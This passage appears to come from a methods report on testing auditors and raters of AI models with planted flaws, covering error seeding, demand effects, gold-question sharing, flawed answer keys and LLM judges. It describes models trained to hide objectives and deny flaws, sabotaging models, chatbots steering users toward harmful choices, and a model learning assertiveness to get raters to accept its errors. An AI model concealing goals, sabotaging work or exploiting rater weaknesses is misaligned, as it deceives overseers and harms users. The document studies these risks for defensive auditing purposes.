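Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can't repeat a test once they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. Anthropic's investigator agent solved Marks and colleagues' test in 13 percent of single runs, where it often stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic had used this test while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar models.

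AuditBench is a collection of 56 models, made by combining 14 planted behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of training the model not to disclose them. All of its published results come from an automated investigator, so they are not evidence about people. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. It identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Grading a searcher on a single planted behaviour is therefore unreliable, as it was to grade a programmer on a single planted defect.

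The investigator could make ten guesses per run, with no penalty for wrong ones. An experimenter using this collection to test people should allow fewer guesses and add models without a planted behaviour, since every model in the collection has one. Each person should see each behaviour only once, in one of its four versions chosen at random.

### Setting the difficulty of the search

An experimenter can make a planted flaw harder to find by making its trigger rarer. If the flaw appears in a fraction q of the conversations that a red-teamer tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

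1 − (1 − q)^n

In 100 conversations, a searcher has a 63 percent chance of seeing a flaw that appears once in 100 and about a 10 percent chance of seeing one that appears once in 1,000. Most people who miss the rarer flaw will never have seen it, so the result is hardly a test of their judgment. But q, the rate at which the flaw appears, also depends on the searcher. One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. A searcher who poses as different kinds of user will see this far sooner than one who always writes as the same person.

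Experimenters can also vary the severity of the behaviour. Of the three saboteurs, the automated agent exposed only one on its own, which Treutlein and colleagues had trained on blatant sabotage. The other two had learned from subtler examples. Blatant sabotage is both more harmful and easier to notice, so an experimenter who wants to know whether people search harder for serious flaws has to vary the harm separately from how easy it is to notice.

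The experimenter can also vary how firmly the model denies having a flaw, by keeping copies from before and after it learns to conceal its objective. In the public version of the hidden-objective model, automated questioning often revealed the objective before the last stage of training and almost never afterwards. Both copies exploited reward-model biases about equally, so comparing how well people find the flaw in each would show how much the denials mislead them.

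Finally, the experimenter decides what the searcher can use, such as chat alone, the training data or the model's internal activations. More access doesn't always help. The best additional tool raised the AuditBench investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 percent, but another lowered it to 22.3 percent, partly because it elicited confessions to faults the model didn't have. People might ignore such false leads or follow them further than the agent did. An experimenter could find out by randomly assigning tools to human teams.

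### Estimating how many flaws remain

Planted flaws can also help to estimate how many real ones the searchers have missed. *Software Quality* traces this technique, called error seeding, to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills at IBM. One member of a testing team plants a known number of faults in a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they find the same share of unplanted faults as of planted ones, then

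estimated unplanted flaws = unplanted flaws found × (flaws planted / planted flaws found)

Suppose a company plants 20 flaws in a model, and its red-teamers find 12 of them along with 30 unplanted ones. The company would estimate that the model has 30 × 20/12 = 50 unplanted flaws, 20 of which are still unfound.

The estimate is wrong if planted flaws are easier or harder to find than the others. The red-teamers found 60 percent of the planted flaws, but the 30 unplanted ones could be a different share of the total:

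| Share of unplanted flaws found | True number | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |

If planted flaws are twice as easy to find as real ones, as in the second row, the estimated total is half the true one, and the estimate of flaws still undiscovered is 20 instead of 70. This error is dangerous because the company may release the model too early. The estimates can also be too high. Andrews, a computer scientist who studied software testing, concluded that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

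Even when planted and unplanted flaws are equally easy to find on average, they may come in different mixtures of easy and hard. Suppose 12 of the 20 planted flaws show up in ordinary conversation and the other 8 need a rare trigger. The red-teamers find 11 of the first kind and 1 of the second. They also find 30 unplanted flaws, 22 ordinary ones and 8 with rare triggers. Separate estimates for the two kinds give 22 × 12/11 = 24 and 8 × 8/1 = 64, for a total of 88, compared with 50 when the two kinds are pooled. The figure of 64 is very uncertain because it depends on a single planted flaw, but it suggests that the company's search may be missing most of the flaws with rare triggers. There may also be faults that nobody finds. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, 25 human auditors between them failed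 to identify 16 of 33 planted faults, even partially.

Chance adds further uncertainty. Finding 12 of the 20 planted flaws is consistent with a long-run rate of about 39 to 81 percent, which puts the number of undiscovered flaws between 7 and 48. If the company had planted 100 flaws and its red-teamers had found 60, that range would narrow to between 13 and 30.

The formula is least useful when red-teamers find no unplanted flaws, because it then gives an estimate of zero however poor the search was. If they have a 60 percent chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, they would miss a single flaw 40 percent of the time. If there were three flaws, they would miss them all 6 percent of the time (0.4³). Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against four or more flaws of the kind the company planted, but not against one or two.

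Deciding what counts as one flaw is harder in language models than in ordinary software. Red-teamers may report flattery, agreement with mistaken users and excessive praise for bad business plans as three flaws when all three are the same tendency. If the 30 unplanted flaws are really 10, the estimate drops from 50 to about 17. The company should therefore have the reports grouped before calculating the estimate, ideally by people who don't know which flaws it planted. It may also need to spread the planted flaws over several copies of the model, because training 20 into one copy could change how each flaw behaves.

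A company can also use the planted flaws to track a search's progress. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* defines the effectiveness of testing up to a given time as the share of planted faults found by then. If red-teamers find 8 of the 20 planted flaws in the first week, 4 in the second and none in the third, another week of the same search will probably find little, and the company should try different people or tools.

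### When red-teamers disagree about what a flaw is

Error seeding assumes that everyone would recognize a planted flaw as a flaw. One of the planted behaviours in AuditBench is flattery that is "sensible and appropriate". A red-teamer may notice it, see nothing wrong with it and leave it out of the report.

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), people's backgrounds had a clearer effect on what they counted as a flaw than on whether they could bring one out. The study had 225 red-teamers try to make a model break safety rules. When the instructions named a demographic group for the model to attack, members of that group made half of the attempts. Their success rate didn't differ significantly from other people's. But when annotators judged the conversations, those from the named group said the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent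 for other annotators (p < 0.01). For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could be chance.

Only 17 percent of these conversations had annotators from both inside and outside the group, so some of the difference may come from the conversations themselves. *DICES Dataset* (2023) avoids this problem by having all 123 of its US raters judge the same 350 adversarial conversations. The researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of raters from each of the 12 combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups.

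Raters who see the same material can still disagree widely. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives the example of a user who suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and gets a cheerful reply. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 25 White raters, 36 percent called it unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. Because these groups are small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration, so a typical gap may be smaller.

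A gap of this size would still matter to a company that decides by majority vote. If these percentages are accurate, a panel of five White raters would call the conversation unsafe about 25 percent of the time, and a panel of five Black raters about 84 percent of the time. Both panels would have seen the flaw, if it is one, so training them to search better would not make them agree.

An experimenter can separate missed flaws from disagreements by showing red-teamers the planted behaviours after the search. If a behaviour never appeared in someone's conversations, their search missed it. If it appeared and they now agree that it is a flaw, they overlooked it. If they still see nothing wrong with it, they disagree with the experimenter, who shouldn't count it as a miss. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the red-teamers see nothing wrong with 3 of the 8 planted behaviours they didn't report.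 They then found 12 of the 17 planted behaviours that they consider flaws, and the estimate of unplanted flaws falls from 50 to about 43.

It also helps to have different people do the searching and the scoring. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used red-teamers' own reports to measure how successful their attacks were. A high score can then mean that a red-teamer is good at finding flaws or has strict standards.

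Some disagreements come from unclear rules rather than different values. For instance, annotators in Weidinger and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. When two annotators' ratings were far apart, a third read the conversation and both explanations before rating it. The researchers kept all three ratings, so a company using this method could see which kinds of cases its rules leave unclear.

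## Whether the results hold outside the test

A company that tests its raters, overseers or red-teamers wants to know how they judge in daily work, when nobody has planted faults. An experiment can measure its participants accurately and still mislead the company, because the people, faults or agent in the test may differ from those in daily work.

### Evaluators who guess the purpose of a test

People who know they are in an experiment may work out what the researcher hopes to find and change their behaviour in response, which is called a demand effect. A rater who sees an unusual number of very confident answers may guess that the experiment is about confidence and check those answers more carefully than usual, or less carefully if they want to be helpful.

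In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured how strong the effect can be by giving people hints. About 19,000 people took part online in 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. In the weak hints, the researchers said they expected people with these instructions to do more (or less) than they normally would. In the strong hints, they said that doing more (or less) would be a favour to them. The "more" and "less" groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations after weak hints and 0.6 after strong ones.

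If overseers' flagging rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as in an earlier example, these averages correspond to about 2 and 9 points. De Quidt and colleagues think even their weak hints revealed more than a typical experiment does, so they expect ordinary demand effects to be small.

However, none of their tasks involved catching errors. An overseer who suspects a test may also try harder just because someone will be scoring the answers, and these hints don't measure that extra effort. The extra effort may be the larger problem for an audit. Suspicion may be one reason the 36 programmers who worked with a coding agent resolved more silent defects in their second round.

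An experimenter can use the same kind of hints to test whether a result would hold despite a demand effect. Suppose some overseers hear that the researchers expect people with their instructions to flag more records than usual, and others hear that the researchers expect fewer. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each group catches.

| | Told "more" | Told "fewer" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged errors | 82 | 79 |
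| Confident errors | 63 | 59 |

The effect of a confident tone is at least 79 − 63 = 16 points and at most 82 − 59 = 23 points, so tone would still matter even if overseers had guessed the hypothesis. These bounds assume that people go along with hints instead of defying them, and that their own guesses influence them less than the hints do. When de Quidt and colleagues applied the method to the effect of pay on effort, the range was 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with weak hints and 0.23 to 1.21 with strong ones, so pay increased effort either way.

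This method needs a larger sample, because each limit is estimated from only half of the people and has its own margin of error. A simpler option is to make the experiment's purpose harder to guess, for instance by showing each person only one version of the agent, but the experimenter can't be sure that this has worked.

### Raters who recognize the test items

Platforms that hire people for small online tasks often check their work by mixing in "gold questions", which have known answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed how workers could identify these questions by pooling information. A browser plug-in turns each item into a short code and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often similar codes appear. Gold questions come from a small pool, so they appear more often than ordinary items.

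Suppose a job has 10,000 ordinary items, each needing three judgments. If each worker judges 100 of them, the job takes 300 workers. Each worker also gets 10 test items from a pool of 100, so a test item appears 30 times on average and an ordinary item only three times. The plug-in can then warn workers which items are probably tests. Generating slightly different versions of each test item doesn't prevent this, because similar items have similar codes.

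Workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the items it marked but did not neglect the others, so their overall work improved. That helps whoever needs the labels, but scores on test items will overstate how well workers do on the other items.

The remedy is a bigger pool of test items, but the company in this example would need 1,000 of them for each to appear as rarely as an ordinary item, and experts would have to write and check ten times as many. It could instead show 100 ordinary items 30 times each as decoys, but this would take 2,700 extra judgments, and a worker who saw a frequently repeated item would still know that it had an even chance of being a test. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that raters can also notice repeated items without any software.

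### Planted faults and the model's own faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than a model's own mistakes, in which case an audit will overstate how many real faults evaluators catch. A planted fault is usually a small change to something that was correct, while a model's own mistake may run through a whole piece of work, and the model has produced the surrounding text or code to fit it.

The cleanest comparison of planted and natural bugs comes from AI reviewers. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to check code written in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Forty-two of the designs came in three versions: one correct, one with a planted bug, and one with a natural bug, which a language model had made unprompted. The reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6 percent) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8 percent). They wrongly rejected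 the correct versions at almost the same rate in both parts of the test, so a general readiness to object can't explain the difference. Mahmud's explanation is that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas a natural bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right.

The gap was also large in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested an automatic system for withholding wrong answers to database questions. The checks that relied on a language model's judgment withheld 70 to 90 percent of planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. This comparison is less clean, because the two sets of errors came from different questions and the system also withheld at least a third of the unchanged correct answers.

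Human evaluators may not show gaps of the same size. The students in Pădurean and colleagues' programming course fixed inserted bugs more often than natural ones, but they also approached the two kinds differently. When the first code they received had a natural bug, 52 percent rewrote their request to the model before trying anything else, compared with 31 percent when the bug was inserted. Many natural bugs came from a misunderstanding between the student and the model, which inserting a bug into correct code doesn't reproduce.

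A company can directly test whether planted faults are as hard to catch as the agent's natural mistakes. It takes pieces of work in which the agent made a mistake, has an expert correct each one, and plants a fault in the corrected copy. It then randomly assigns each overseer to see the natural or the planted version. If overseers catch 80 of 100 planted faults and 60 of 100 natural ones, the difference is 20 points with a margin of error of about 12 points. Planted faults are then clearly easier to catch, but the gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 32 points.

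The company can compare the kinds of fault by asking people to guess which ones are natural. *CLFEC* (2026) did this with errors in Chinese professional writing. Two annotators each judged 71.5 percent of the constructed errors to be natural, compared with 89.5 and 79.5 percent of the real ones. Counting each "artificial" judgment as a flag gives d′ values of about 0.69 and 0.26, so the annotators could tell the two apart only slightly. But a fault that looks natural may still be easy to find, so the company needs both comparisons.

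A computer can compare planted errors with natural ones if the errors are simple enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that a program for planting errors in multiplication could exactly reproduce 95 to 99 percent of the models' own mistakes. This shows that the planted errors include nearly all of the natural ones, though not necessarily in the same proportions. Exact matching wouldn't work for essays, where two mistakes are rarely identical.

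The audit itself could use natural faults, but these are hard to collect. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of faulty programs, uses inserted bugs on the grounds that collecting language models' natural faults at scale is infeasible. Researchers often can't tell which code a model wrote, and much of that code is private. A company can identify and access the code its own agent wrote, but it can reuse only the mistakes that somebody caught, so the ones that are hardest to catch will be missing.

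An expert also has to confirm that each natural fault is really a fault. Mahmud's collection originally had 120 pairs of correct and buggy designs, and the buggy version in each pair had failed a simulation. In six pairs, the supposedly buggy version worked as well as the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had apparently missed.

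### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the ground truth become more serious as models improve. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the final answers right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In all of these cases, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

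If an experimenter had used the original solutions to test human judges, anyone who accepted Astra's answers to those problems would have been marked down for missing an error.

The better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are really errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the model and the key are never wrong on the same question. A model that gets 200 questions wrong will disagree with the key on 250, and the key will be wrong on 20 percent of those. A model that gets only 20 wrong will disagree with the same key on 70, and the key will be wrong on 71 percent of those.

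In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an even higher share when physicists reviewed questions that models had apparently failed. In the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 cases (97 percent) to a flawed question, a wrong solution or a grading error, and only four to the model. The share is so high partly because the review covered only questions on which every attempt by a strong model had been marked wrong, so 97 percent is not the benchmarks' error rate. The review also missed any questions on which the model and the answer key share a mistake.

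Expert review is the most general remedy, but it is slow and expensive. Physicists had to repair 29 of the 50 questions in a benchmark on condensed matter. Another benchmark's team lacked the people and expertise to review more than 56 of its 70 problems.

Planting faults avoids some of this work, because the experimenter knows what changed. But someone still has to confirm that the original was correct, and the available experts may not be able to do that if the model has surpassed them. One option is to use only tasks whose answers can be checked independently, such as writing a formal proof or predicting the result of a laboratory experiment that has been run but not published. Mahmud's simulator shows that such a check can be wrong too.

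For judgments of quality, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes testing annotators with comparisons whose answers are highly certain. Such comparisons tend to be easy, so a rater who gets them all right has shown attention and basic competence, but not necessarily the ability to choose well between two sophisticated responses.

### How results age

A result can become outdated when the agent changes. The natural bugs in Mahmud's test came mostly from one family of models, Qwen2.5-Coder, and newer models may make different mistakes. A redesigned screen may also reveal faults that the old one hid.

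Evaluators' preferences change as well. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the preference for warm chatbots faded so much that a result from the first day would have been out of date by the end of the month. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. If so, a product launch or a scandal could shift public opinion, and therefore ratings, without any change in the agent.

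The remedy is to repeat part of the test regularly. A company could give evaluators the same core set of items every few months, along with new ones based on the agent's latest behaviour. If scores on the core set change, the evaluators or their working conditions have probably changed. If only scores on the new items change, the agent has probably become easier or harder to judge. But evaluators are more likely to recognize items that are reused, so the company should show each person only a few of the core items, and each item only once.

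### Volunteers and professional staff

Many experiments recruit participants from online marketplaces, where people do small tasks for pay. These workers are not typical of the public or of professional evaluators. For most of their experiments, de Quidt and colleagues recruited only workers who had completed more than 500 tasks. They recruited from the pool so quickly that only about 36 percent of participants in two later experiments were new to their research. Someone who has taken part in hundreds of studies may be better than a company's overseer at noticing an attention check or guessing a hypothesis.

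Experts can be just as unrepresentative. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested contractors from the group that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. They caught far fewer inserted bugs than language models did, despite spending a median of 50 minutes on each task. They had experience with Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that a task required. The paper notes that better human performance is possible. But these contractors are more informative about errors in ChatGPT's training data than the world's best programmers would be.

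If testing the actual staff is too expensive, an experimenter can adjust the results for measured differences between the participants and the staff. In the coding-agent experiment, programmers who rated themselves advanced resolved 57 percent of silent defects, intermediates 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. At those rates, a group that is 20 percent advanced, 50 percent intermediate and 30 percent beginner would be expected to resolve 36 percent. If the company's staff are 70 percent advanced and 30 percent intermediate, the estimate rises to about 52 percent.

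This adjustment corrects only for self-rated skill. Professionals may also check more carefully because their jobs depend on it, or less carefully because they have seen the agent succeed many times. The company can check for such differences by giving a small sample of its staff the same items as the volunteers. If the two groups still differ after the adjustment, it shouldn't rely on results from volunteers alone.

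### Can language models stand in for evaluators?

Replacing human participants with language models would make experiments much cheaper. But models can respond to features that people ignore, and ignore features that people respond to. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three models that return a choice or a score without explanation. They collected 702,000 judgments of jokes, answers and summaries, changing only how they presented each text.

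In one test, the models chose the funnier of two short texts. Agrawal and Mamidi labeled one text as preferred by 80 percent of previous readers and the other as preferred by 20 percent, and told the models to judge only the texts. They then swapped the labels.

| Model | Choices that changed when the labels were swapped | Choices that changed when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 22.0% | 3.2% |
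| Clef Flash | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity Decider | 40.4% | 0.1% |

Perplexity Decider was the most consistent model when nothing changed but also the most easily swayed by the labels, so consistency is not evidence that a model ignores irrelevant cues. Clef Flash's judgments depended on the wording of the question. For 68 percent of pairs, it picked the same answer whether the researchers asked for the more helpful or the less helpful one.

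Agrawal and Mamidi didn't show these cues to people, so we can't tell from their results whether humans would react the same way. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) compared models with people directly. Language models had given answers lower scores when the researchers added certain markers, such as a mention of an authority or of other people's opinions, without changing the answer itself. When human raters saw the same markers, their average ratings stayed within 0.30 points of the neutral value. An experimenter who used only models would have reported biases that these people did not show to any large degree.

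*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that two other cues, fake references and rich formatting, sway both people and language models. The evidence on expressed uncertainty is mixed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which language models penalized it and humans didn't, but the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had less confidence in answers that sounded unsure. Models therefore have to be tested as substitutes for people on each cue and each kind of judgment.

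Whether the results hold also depends on which people the model is meant to replace. When Jev scored the relevance of summaries, its scores correlated at 0.597 with experts' ratings but only 0.061 with crowdworkers' ratings. Some of this gap may be because the crowdworkers' ratings were noisier. Still, a company that validated the model against experts could badly mispredict its crowdworkers' ratings.

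Running a model many times doesn't reproduce the variety in a group of people either. When Mahmud drew five verdicts on each piece of code from each of three models, a model's five verdicts all matched in 93 to 94 percent of cases. A thousand such runs would give a precise estimate of how one model tends to judge code, but they wouldn't show how much human reviewers differ from one another.

*AI Behavioral Science* distinguishes between using AI to simulate people, to predict their behaviour and to run experiments, and argues that each use needs its own kind of validation. One way to combine simulation with human data is to have the model judge every item and people judge a random sample of them:

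corrected effect = model's effect on all items + (human effect − model's effect) on the sample

Suppose a confident tone lowers the model's hit rate by 12 points on all 2,000 items. On a sample of 200 of those items, it lowers the model's hit rate by 11 points and people's by 5. The corrected estimate of the effect on people is 12 + (5 − 11) = 6 points. This estimate can be more precise than one from the human data alone, but only if the items where tone affects the model most also tend to be those where it affects people most. Otherwise the model's judgments add noise. Models are also useful for finding ambiguous items before people see them, but an experimenter who tests only the cues that sway models will miss any that sway only people.

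### Consent, cover stories and debriefing

Telling evaluators everything in advance would spoil most of these experiments. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with these chatbots and 13 percent with a neutral one.

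To protect participants, the researchers excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, used only hypothetical decisions, and afterwards explained the study's aims and the best choice in each scenario. The explanation was important because few participants had noticed the manipulation. Between 8 and 29 percent of those in the manipulated groups mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, and most found the chatbot helpful.

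Debriefing also matters in milder experiments. A rater who accepted a planted claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934 should not go on believing it. But debriefed raters can describe the planted errors to colleagues, so an experimenter may have to delay debriefing until everyone has finished.

Withholding details is different from telling people something false. A false cover story can also damage later experiments, because people who expect to be misled stop believing instructions. De Quidt and colleagues point out that their method fails if participants treat hints as a trick. They worded each hint to be true, since they did expect participants who heard "more" to do more.

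For most audits, a truthful general notice is enough, and marking some of the test items openly may improve the work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that in labelling tasks, such as marking objects in images, openly marked test items maintained quality best when workers got them at the start and regularly afterwards. Warnings and bonuses based on the test results improved quality further. But visible tests measure how people work when they know they are being tested, so a company still needs hidden ones to learn about the rest of their work.

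### Scores and individual workers

The benefit of warnings and bonuses is a reason to let scores affect individuals, but doing so risks punishing people for bad luck. Suppose a company dismisses anyone who catches fewer than 60 percent of 20 planted faults. An overseer whose true hit rate is 75 percent has a 4 percent chance of failing. With four such tests a year, the chance of failing at least one is about 15 percent. The company may also dismiss people who judged correctly if the answer key is wrong.

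Harsh consequences can also spoil the measurement, because people who could lose their jobs over a low score have a strong reason to share test items, as in Checco and colleagues' scheme. Checco and colleagues see such sharing as a way to correct an imbalance of power, because the people who commission the work fully control decisions about its quality. They argue that companies should base quality control on trust instead of surveillance.

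A company could limit the harm by basing warnings and bonuses on visible tests, with published rules and a right to challenge the answer key. It could then use the hidden tests only for group averages and each person's own feedback. The company would learn less about individuals, but people would be less likely to treat the hidden tests as a trap.

### Weaknesses that a model could exploit

Measuring a weakness in human evaluators can help developers correct it, but it can also help them train a system to exploit it. In the earlier example of a rater audit, three steps of assertiveness offset one error. A developer who wanted higher ratings could therefore gain as much by making every answer one step more assertive as by removing one error from every third answer, and the first option is probably much easier.

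Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help someone manipulate people, but think exposing the risk is more important. One of their results offers some support for this view, since chatbots given a list of psychological tactics changed people's decisions about as often as chatbots given only the hidden goal. Publishing such a list may therefore add little to what a model can already do. Detailed measurements of one company's raters would be more useful to an attacker, because they show which errors those raters miss.

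A company can publish the size of an effect without releasing the test items or the results for individual raters. It can also withhold these details from the team that trains the model until the company has corrected the weakness in the raters' judgment. The model could still learn to exploit the weakness during training, even if nobody has described it. The company can check for this by measuring how assertive the model's answers are before and after training. If assertiveness has risen more in wrong answers than in right ones, the model may have learned to make raters accept its errors.
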